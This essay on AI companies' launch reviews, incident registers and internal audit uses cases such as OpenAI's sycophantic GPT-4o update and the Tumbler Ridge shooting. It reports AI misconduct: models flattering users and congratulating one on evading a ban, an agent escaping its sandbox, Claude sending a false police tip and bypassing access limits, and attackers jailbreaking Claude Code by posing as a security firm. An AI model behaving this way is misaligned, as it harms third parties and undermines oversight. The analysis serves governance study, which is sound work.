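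OpenAI then had to choose whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had doubts. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming a person or committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision-maker read the testers' own words or a summary that put the scores first.

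The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That is probably right, but it is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers may find something slightly odd in most new models, and OpenAI did not report how often their earlier doubts had proved unfounded. The missing test is a stronger reason to criticize the company, because it already knew about the risk.

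A small trial is also bad at finding rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Suppose the update seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000 each week. A trial with 100,000 people would include about 10 of those users, and some of the 10 might give the model a thumbs-up. After a full release, the number would be 50,000 a week. (The rate of harm and the size of the trial are invented.)

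By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed its system prompt late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also started adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises in the week after the rollback, and a published count of the launches it has since delayed over such behaviour problems would be much better evidence that the blocking rule works.

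### A joint review, step by step

A joint launch review could have given the testers' doubts fairer consideration. The procedure below is a proposal, not any company's documented practice, though OpenAI's documents contain several parts of it. Applying it to the April update shows how it might work.

The review starts with a one- or two-page description of the release, which all the teams agree on before testing. It covers what will change, who will get it, what those people use the product for, which version each team will test, and how quickly the company could reverse the release. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update. A description written from the users' side would have mentioned a change in how ChatGPT responds to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom ask it for deeply personal advice. If the release changes later, the teams use the description to decide which tests to repeat.

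Each team then writes its findings before reading anyone else's, so that a confident early report doesn't influence the rest. The findings should include a list of what the team did not test, which is often the most useful part. With such a list, someone at OpenAI would have had to write that there was no test for sycophancy, and someone else would have had to read it.

Next, the teams meet to discuss how their risks interact. They have all read the findings, so nobody needs to present them. They look for risks that are acceptable separately but not together, and for safeguards that cause problems elsewhere, such as a stricter biology filter that also blocks harmless questions in Portuguese more often. OpenAI's April update combined a reward for pleasing people with changes to the model's memory of them. OpenAI later saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence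 of a broad effect. At a meeting like this, someone might have suggested testing the reward and the memory changes together over a long series of conversations.

One named person makes the decision and writes down the reasons and a reply to each serious finding. If possible, this should be someone who manages both safety and product, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

Anyone who disagrees records the objection in their own words, preferably with a prediction. The company can check a prediction like "users will complain within two weeks that it praises bad plans", while "it feels off" is easy to dismiss. After 20 or 30 launches, the predictions would show whose instincts deserve more weight. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires records of the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning but doesn't mention minority views.

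An approval can also come with conditions. The decision-maker could have released the April update to 1% of users for two weeks, kept the old version ready, and named the complaints that would trigger a rollback. OpenAI already releases some capabilities conditionally. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company gives vetted specialists greater access through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences.

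Finally, the group should set a date to re-examine the decision and compare its predictions with evidence found after release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification for accepting a severe risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Adding a fixed date is useful because the re-examination then doesn't depend on someone noticing that the conditions have changed.

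The full procedure might take a week or more, which is too long for every minor correction. A company could use a shorter version for small changes, but it should judge size by the effect on users, not by the amount of engineering. OpenAI concluded from the April update that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Advice, shared approval and vetoes

In such a review, safety teams can advise the person who decides, share the decision, or have a veto.

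Having reviewers only advise is the fastest arrangement and leaves one person clearly responsible for the decision, but that person can ignore the advice. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes its final decisions. Leadership can also act without the group's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster" a launch, but this lets an executive in a hurry skip the advice altogether. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to end leadership's override would give the group something close to a veto.

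When a product executive and a safety executive must both approve a launch, the safety side can bargain over the launch itself, not just the wording of a memo. But either executive can delay the release by not replying, and each may assume the other has checked the details. A deadline for replies helps prevent delays, and requiring separate written reasons from each executive helps ensure that both check the details.

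A veto gives a specialist the most protection from a launch date, but it is expensive if several teams have one. Suppose three teams each wrongly object to 10% of harmless releases, and do so independently. If any team can block a release, the share of harmless releases that the company blocks is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If blocking a release takes two objections, the figure falls to about 3%. But this rule would be dangerous for specialist risks. The biologists may be the only people who can recognise a biological danger, and the other two teams would outvote them. A veto limited to the holder's own field avoids both problems better than a vote does. Even so, colleagues may stop looking for a danger once someone else has the power to block a release over it, and executives may give the veto to someone accommodating.

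There is a little evidence of a veto in use. OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its safety committee can require the company to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site that monitors the company's nonprofit, quotes Zico Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before a final review. These requests for information may matter more than the two requests for delay, because staff who expect them will gather better evidence beforehand.

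For most companies, a temporary hold is probably the best compromise. The head of each safety team could stop a release for up to ten working days by giving written reasons from the team's own field. An executive senior to both the safety and product teams would then have to decide and sign the reasons for the decision. Careless holds would soon be on record, and a product manager couldn't get past an objection by waiting for the launch date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar but much faster rule for the company's research systems. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

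### Thresholds for catastrophes, judgement for everyday harms

Formal stopping rules exist mainly for catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. Companies usually weigh evidence of bias or emotional harm as part of a general judgement about whether the product is good enough.

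There are sound reasons for the difference. A company can't undo the deaths if its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it can often reverse an ordinary fault within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Catastrophic-risk staff can also describe a dangerous capability in advance, whereas every chatbot gives some biased or harmful answers, so a rule against any such harm would block every release. Safeguards against everyday harms also have drawbacks for users, and someone has to weigh a filter's mistakes against the abuse it prevents.

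But this arrangement assumes that everyday harm stays small, and small harms can add up to a very large one across 500 million users. The tests also tend to follow the formal rules. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches directly. The Preparedness Framework would have been little help with the April update, although OpenAI had revised it only ten days before the rollout finished. The framework covers incremental updates if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly, but the April update made GPT-4o more flattering without making it more capable of building weapons.

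OpenAI's test scores indicate only that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group then judges from all the evidence whether it has. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, critics argued that at least one had already met the Critical definition for cybersecurity. One of them was the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a reason to wait for more evidence, because it also bears the losses from any delay that follows.

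The rule for uncertain cases is as important as the threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Similarly, after deciding that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it imposed stricter monitoring on August 7, 2026, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It gave something up by taking these steps, so they are stronger evidence of commitment than the framework's text.

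Companies can write stopping rules for everyday harms too, if they compare a new model with the one it will replace. A rule might require a written exception if the new model agrees with users' false statements more often than the old one, or if its rate of wrongful refusals in any major language is more than 50% above the rate in English. The executive could still approve the launch, but the product team would have to justify the exception, whereas normally the responsible-AI team has to justify the delay.

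### Rules at four companies

METR lists internal and external oversight among the common elements of frontier safety policies, but companies arrange it differently. This comparison uses the 2025 versions of four companies' policies, which the companies can revise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If they chose to proceed with a model near a threshold, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gave the decision to the executives responsible for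 AI governance. Staff had to show them that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

| Company | Who decides | Type of decision right | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Shared approval | The board and the trust receive the decision before the company proceeds |
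| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Approval by committee | Depends on which body reviews the case |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Advice from staff | The company's wider governance process |

Anthropic's rule gives the safety side the most formal power of the four policies, although the value of that power depends on whether the officer could refuse the chief executive and keep the job. None of the policies gives the head of trust and safety or the head of responsible AI a veto.

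Microsoft had a separate formal route for everyday harms. Its 2022 Responsible AI Standard required an impact assessment for AI systems and further review of "sensitive uses" by the Office of Responsible AI. These included systems that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or cause physical or psychological injury. This process guarantees that somebody examines the risk, but it doesn't specify how much harm is too much.

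### Meta's chatbot rules

Bringing more teams into a review doesn't guarantee a good decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on what chatbot behavior to accept. The guidelines allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

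Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, but had not revised some of the other passages that the reporters raised. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

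The case differs from the GPT-4o release because Meta was approving rules for chatbots in general, not one update, and because there is no public record of anyone objecting. Meta says the passages were an error, which would mean that several teams approved the document without catching it. Some approvers may instead have read the passages and accepted them. An additional signature would not have helped much in either case.

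A list of approvers also gives no indication of what each person reviewed. A lawyer may have checked whether the rules were legal, an engineer whether contractors could apply them, and the ethicist a chapter on some other subject. Everyone could then have assumed that a colleague had dealt with the examples about children. (The functions that Reuters listed did not include trust and safety, whose staff often have experience of child protection, but the list may have been incomplete.)

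The separate findings in a joint review would address part of this problem, because each team would have to state what it examined and what it left out. An outsider could make a smaller request, that each approver name one change they asked for. If the chief ethicist and the lawyers can't name any in 200 pages, their approval was probably a formality.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's staged reviews

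A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one makes a company explain why its evidence justifies a decision. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used safety cases for years. The company starts with a claim, such as "a novice can't use this model to make a known biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims that people can test.

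OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three claims that could support a decision to launch: the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, monitoring stops misuse before it does unacceptable harm, and only trustworthy people get access to the dangerous capability. Each claim needs its own evidence. Testers can try to break the refusals, and trust and safety can report how quickly reviewers stopped similar misuse in the past. If the monitoring claim depends on reviewers answering within an hour, and they usually take two days, the company can see before launch a gap that it could easily miss in a list of passed tests.

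In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody anticipated. A persuasive safety argument can also leave out the most important risk, so someone outside the team that wrote it should try to refute it.

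OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes staged reviews in which staff examine both the model and the safeguards. The company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, which leaves open how many it sees.

Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, staff test whether it evades security restrictions and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before a public release, they run more safety tests and automated attacks, and outside testers also examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use. Reviewing in stages is useful because evidence from one stage can change the decision at the next.

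A decision to stop also has to work in practice. OpenAI's central Control Room system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but its value depends on how soon someone gives that order. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a fault in its isolated environment and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had described a much shorter time, 30 minutes, for the most serious category of alerts, which may have included this one.

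The system covers the three kinds of harm unevenly. OpenAI's heading for the public stage is "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale", and the safeguards that 日本時事新聞 describes address only those two subjects. They cover most of a catastrophic-risk team's work and part of a trust and safety team's. The account doesn't mention bias, wrongful refusals or emotional reliance. OpenAI may well review them elsewhere, since the document is about frontier risk and the company promised in 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch. If so, someone still has to combine the two reviews before the release.

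The new system might catch another sycophantic update, because flattery is an alignment failure and employees would use the model before its release. But they might still miss it, since people at work mostly ask for help with code and documents, not with personal problems such as a failing marriage. A model could also pass every review that 日本時事新聞 describes and still refuse harmless science questions twice as often in Portuguese as in English.

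## Passing warnings from users and incidents between teams

Companies often discover faults like these only when people use the product. The first employee to notice one is usually a trust and safety reviewer, who can close an account but can't retrain the model or rewrite the company's policy, so someone has to take the evidence to the people who can.

### From a flagged conversation to a new test

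OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the start of this process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages. The reviewer can dismiss it, act against the account or escalate it for closer study. Investigators then assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

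All of these outcomes concern the user. OpenAI says it also improves its models and criteria in response to what it observes, but it doesn't describe how a reviewer's case reaches the staff who would make the improvement. A company has to design that handoff deliberately. After the human review, someone rates the case's severity and sends it to a named person on the other team, with a deadline. That person records a decision, even if it is to change nothing, and the case stays open until any new test or rule is in place.

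Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write scam messages by claiming to train bank staff. Banning the account stops one person. If the reviewer also passes the case to a tester, the tester can write 50 variations of the trick and run them on every later model. If 12 of them work, engineers know what to fix. A policy writer also has to decide how the chatbot should respond to people who actually train bank staff, since they will ask for much the same thing.

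### One register for three teams

An incident register is a shared list of things that went wrong or nearly did. It differs from a risk register, which *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes as a catalogue of known hazards with their likelihood, impact and planned response. The two should refer to each other, because an incident that matches no listed risk reveals a gap in the risk register.

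Each team can keep its own case system and copy a short entry into the register. The entry needs the model version, the product, the language, the safeguard that failed, the severity, the recipient and the deadline, with the decision and the reason for it added later. It also needs separate dates for when the incident happened, when someone noticed it and when the recipient heard about it, so that people can tell whether detection or communication was slow.

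The register should have a category for incidents that fit nowhere else, and someone should read those entries every month. Mengesha criticises frontier safety policies for sorting their triggers by type of hazard, which leaves no clear response to cases such as slowly emerging psychological harm among vulnerable users. Reviewers may see that harm as hundreds of conversations, none of which would justify an alarm on its own.

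### A severity scale with two ratings

A single severity scale tends to suit either frequent small harms or rare catastrophes, but not both. If the scale is based on the number of victims, a credible warning of an attack scores zero until the attack happens. Wrongly refused questions never become a top priority on a scale based only on the worst possible outcome, even when there are thousands of them.

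One solution is to rate separately the harm so far and the harm that could follow, then use the higher rating. The levels and deadlines below are invented.

| Level | Harm so far | Harm that could follow | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people, easily put right | Minor | 30 days |
| 2 | Hundreds of people, easily put right | Serious for one person | 7 days |
| 3 | Tens of thousands of people with minor harm, or one with serious harm | Serious for many people | 24 hours |
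| 4 | A death or damage on a large scale | A death or damage on a large scale | 4 hours |

A filter that wrongly refuses 40,000 people's science questions in Portuguese is rated 3 for harm so far and 1 for what could follow, so it is a level 3 case. A case in which a user describes shooting people gets no rating for harm so far but a 4 for what could follow, and a specialist has to look at it within four hours. Averaging the two ratings would put the shooting case in the middle of the queue.

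Most people who write about shootings are novelists, gamers or people following the news, so the first reviewer should be able to dismiss obvious fiction. For the rest, the reviewer records how credible the threat seems, separately from its severity. Severity determines how soon a specialist looks at the case, and credibility affects what the specialist does. A company should count how many level 4 cases its specialists can read in a day before it promises a deadline.

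Other industries have found shared scales and fixed deadlines useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so people can understand a report without debating its terms. The International Health Regulations set time limits for passing on signs of an outbreak. Mengesha cites both as models for coordination between AI companies and governments. They should be easier to copy inside one company, where an executive can require everyone to use the same scale. He also warns that AI harms have less clear boundaries than nuclear accidents, so staff will disagree about some ratings. When they do, the higher rating should stand until somebody has investigated.

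### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first detailed account of how OpenAI handled posts by the suspect, Van Rootselaar. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

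OpenAI has confirmed much of this. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. The company banned the account but, according to O'Leary (2026), "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

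It is less clear who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints from people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. One complaint alleges Lehane's role "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part in these decisions. He did not say who made this one.

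The evidence is therefore strong for the flag, the review and the ban. It is fairly good for the internal debate, which unnamed people familiar with it described to the newspaper. The claim that public relations staff overruled the investigators is only an allegation so far.

In all of these accounts, the warning reached people who had the power to act on it. Better channels inside OpenAI would not have changed the decision in June, but a different threshold might have. The leaders were arguably right that the threat was not "imminent", since the attack was eight months away. But a warning that comes months ahead leaves more time to help someone than one that comes an hour before, which is a good reason to doubt that imminence is the right test.

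### What became known only later

The most disturbing evidence emerged after the attack, and the staff who met in June could not have seen much of it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released the attacker's name, according to O'Leary.

Court filings from December quote the conversations at length. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the attacker asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying guns between June 2025 and February 2026. The filings also allege that ChatGPT congratulated the attacker on evading the ban. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quoted passages, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge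 shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that an earlier Mother Jones article also described the conversations but did not disclose its sources.

If the quotations are accurate, they matter a great deal for judging the second account but much less for judging the June decision, since that judgment depends on what the attacker had written by then.

The Wall Street Journal reported that police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The best argument for a referral is that a violent scenario that looked ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked much more serious to an officer who knew about the guns and the earlier visits. This doesn't prove that a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police had already intervened once.

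The ban enforced the company's rules, but it also closed the account that investigators knew to watch, and the person still had whatever intentions had worried them. When a company bans someone for possible violence, it should keep the case open for a while and have a named investigator check for new accounts.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company will consider a referral, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

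The letter says that OpenAI brought in the experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If the new criteria also took effect before February 10, rechecking old cases could have brought the June account back to someone's attention. There is no public evidence that OpenAI rechecked them before the attack. In March, the Canadian minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and he said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026).

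A shared register makes it much easier to revisit closed cases when a company changes a threshold. The company can search for cases that fell short of the old threshold but would meet the new one, starting with those that staff disagreed about. Reopening 200 cases might take two investigators a week.

The testers should receive the case too. If the filings are right about the second account, one useful test would have a simulated user tell the model about a ban for violent content and then ask how to avoid notice. Another would spread a violent plan over several weeks of conversation, because single-message tests can't detect a pattern. OpenAI wrote in April that it had made ChatGPT better at recognising subtle warning signs across long conversations.

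### The case against reporting more users

If a company responded to an attack by reporting every user who worried it, it would give the police the names of many harmless people. In an invented example, reviewers read 100,000 violent conversations a year, and 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 5 of those 10 to the police, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 harmless people. Under a looser rule, it refers 8 of the 10 and 2% of the others, or about 2,000 harmless people. The looser rule adds three future attackers and about 1,900 harmless people to the referrals.

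Some of those people would be in danger themselves. Armed officers can make a mental-health crisis worse, as many readers told Futurism. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would guard against swatting, in which someone poses as another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Police who receive too many weak referrals may start to ignore them. Mengesha argues more generally that false alarms erode a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

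Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about how companies handle these cases rather than more reports to the police. *Between 988 and 911* takes a middle course. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, it would have human reviewers refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and let companies use their discretion over content that is concerning but not clearly illegal. For users in crisis, it suggests a possible link to 988, the American crisis line. The account from June 2025 would probably have fallen under the company's discretion, so this framework would not have settled the argument among OpenAI's staff.

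The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how the police handle a referral. If they send armed officers to every address, 1,900 extra referrals are hard to defend. If they check the name against their own records first, most of the 1,900 people would never know they had been referred, although the police would still hold a report about each of them. In Tumbler Ridge, the police would have found the earlier visits and the guns through such a check. A company should therefore agree on the procedure with the police before it loosens its criteria, which is a good reason to have the direct contact that OpenAI promised Canada.

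### Sharing user data inside the company

Users also have a claim to privacy from the company's own staff. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. A register that copied whole conversations to three teams would undo much of that protection.

Most recipients don't need to know who the user is. A tester needs the trick that got past the safeguard, and a reviewer can rewrite it with an invented person and place. A responsible-AI researcher who studies wrongful refusals needs counts by language and subject, leaving out very small groups in which a reader might recognise someone. The register can identify the account by a random code, and only investigators need the key linking that code to a name. When someone else has a good reason to read the original, an investigator can grant access for a few days, and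 the system can log it.

A few tasks do require knowing who the user is. Investigators can't recognise a banned user who returns unless the company keeps some record of the old account, such as the device it was used on. (The filings say that Van Rootselaar opened the second account on the same device.) Deleting everything on the day of a ban protects the user's privacy but makes this impossible. A company could instead keep a small set of identifiers for a fixed period, only for bans over serious violence, and forbid other teams from using them.

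Privacy rules can also become an excuse for not passing on a warning. If a reviewer isn't allowed to send a conversation to the biologist who could judge it, the rule should specify who can approve an exception and how quickly. Four hours is a reasonable limit for a level 4 case, because a slower approval would come after the deadline for the decision.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

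Incidents can also start inside the company and reach people who have never used its products. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips on unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

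CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the model had sent the tip. Those 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to tell anyone, so a register needs separate dates for discovery and notification.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, while the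 police stressed that unsolved murders involve "real victims, grieving families". The two-part scale can accommodate both views, since the harm so far was level 1 but a false tip that reached a detective could have misdirected a murder inquiry.

An ordinary abuse team would have had little chance of catching this. No customer had broken a rule, and nobody complained, because the site's spam filter had already dealt with the tip. Someone had to search the records of the company's own tests, and Anthropic had recently learned how easily such a search can miss incidents. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according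 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 70 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out less severe ones. The police heard about the false tip a month later.

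*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built a classifier meant to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, since a model working on live web pages is expected to be online. Cutting off access addresses that problem more directly but makes the tests less realistic. If a company restores access, it should appoint someone to receive outside complaints and give that person a way to trace each one to the test that caused it.

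### What an abuse investigation can teach testers

Companies publish some of their abuse cases as threat-intelligence reports, which describe who misused a model, how they did it and how the company responded. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) shows how much the other teams can learn from an investigation.

In September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed suspicious activity and spent about ten days working out its extent. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic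 banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

The attack gives staff who test dangerous capabilities evidence of what a determined group can do with a model against real targets, which a laboratory test can only approximate. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. Testers can measure whether the next model makes fewer of these mistakes, and treat any improvement as an increase in danger. The attackers' false claim to be a security company creates a problem for policy staff, because real security companies make the same requests.

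Anthropic is the only source for this account, and outside security researchers complained that it contained few technical details they could check. A published report also can't show how quickly the investigators' findings reached the testers, or whether the testers changed anything in response. The register could show both if the campaign's entry includes the date a tester received it and a link to the test that followed.

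## Checking the whole system independently

A shared incident register is only useful if it is accurate, and the people who keep it are badly placed to check it because they have a reason to hide their own mistakes. A reviewer might leave the date blank after passing a case on late, or a tester might mark the case closed after ignoring it. Banks, airlines and many other companies deal with this problem by using the three lines of defence model, in which one group owns a risk, a second oversees how it is managed, and a third independently audits both.

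### Who stands in each line

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the model would apply to an AI company. The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product, because they create the risk and are closest to it. At a research laboratory, it runs from project leaders up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The second line gives those people expert help, but also monitors and challenges them. Schuett includes risk managers, who report to a chief risk officer, and lawyers and compliance staff, who report to a chief legal or compliance officer.

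The third line is internal audit, a unit that examines the other two and reports to the board of directors. Most directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives.

Safety teams are hard to place in this scheme. Schuett notes that technical safety and ethics staff rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and advises companies, a little tentatively, not to give them second-line duties. But they already do second-line work when they review someone else's launch, and first-line work when they run a safeguard themselves, as trust and safety staff do with a filter. It is easier to assign lines to tasks than to teams, and to forbid anyone from reviewing their own work. The table does this with roles that exist at AI companies, though the assignments are an interpretation because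 the companies don't describe these roles in terms of the three lines.

| Line | Task | Roles that do it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build models and products, and run their safeguards | Research leads; product managers; Anthropic's Safeguards staff when they operate classifiers |
| Second | Set rules and challenge the first line's evidence | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and chief compliance officer; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
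| Third | Audit both | Internal auditors at Microsoft and at Google's parent company, Alphabet |
| Board | Oversee the executives and receive the audits | The safety committee of OpenAI's board |

The third line, internal audit, is the weakest. Schuett found in 2022 that internal auditors at the big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, and that the smaller research laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

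### How the model closes gaps

A risk can go uncovered because nobody is responsible for it, because two teams each think the other has it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or knowledge to act. Schuett argues that the three lines model helps with all of these. Under the model, each risk has an owner who works close to it, specialists help that owner, and an auditor looks for what everyone else has missed. A risk-ownership map assigns the owners, but the people who fill it in can't easily see what they have left out.

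An auditor who compared OpenAI's Model Spec with the list of launch tests for the GPT-4o update could have found in an afternoon that there was no test for sycophancy, even without knowing much about machine learning.

One objection is that serious gaps in coverage may be rare. Schuett points to a public database of AI incidents that contains several cases rated moderate or severe. Some of them probably began with such a gap, but Schuett admits that this is speculation because there are no public data on the causes. Another objection is that alert, willing staff matter more than any governance model. Schuett replies that a company needs both. That is true, so a company that adopts the three lines without such staff can get very little from them.

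The model is well known but has been little tested. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this doesn't show that risk actually fell more in the audited units.

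### Where the three lines fail

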